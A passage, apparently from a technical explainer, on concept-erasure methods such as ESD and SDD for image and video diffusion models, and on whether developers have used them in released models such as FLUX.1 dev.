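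The same subtraction can be applied to a text-to-video model that predicts velocities for a whole clip, so video would be a natural next step. *Double Projections* cites work that extends concept erasure to text-to-video models, but none of the comparisons above includes ESD on video.

### Has anyone used it in a released product?

No developer of a major image generator appears to have said publicly that it used ESD or SDD on a released model. The edited Stable Diffusion weights on Gandikota and colleagues' project site are research releases. When Grebe and colleagues tested Black Forest Labs' unmodified FLUX.1 dev with simple prompts, it produced detectable nudity in 77 of 100 images. If anyone tried to erase nudity from that model before its release, the attempt had little effect.

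A developer could use such a method without announcing it, and outside tests of a finished model can't easily distinguish negative guidance from filtered training data or other fine-tuning. Unlike outside researchers, developers can also filter the training images, or erase a concept before distilling guidance into the model, while the unconditional prediction is still available. For FLUX, erasing the concept first would avoid the main theoretical difficulty with ESD, although the distillation would then have to preserve the edit.
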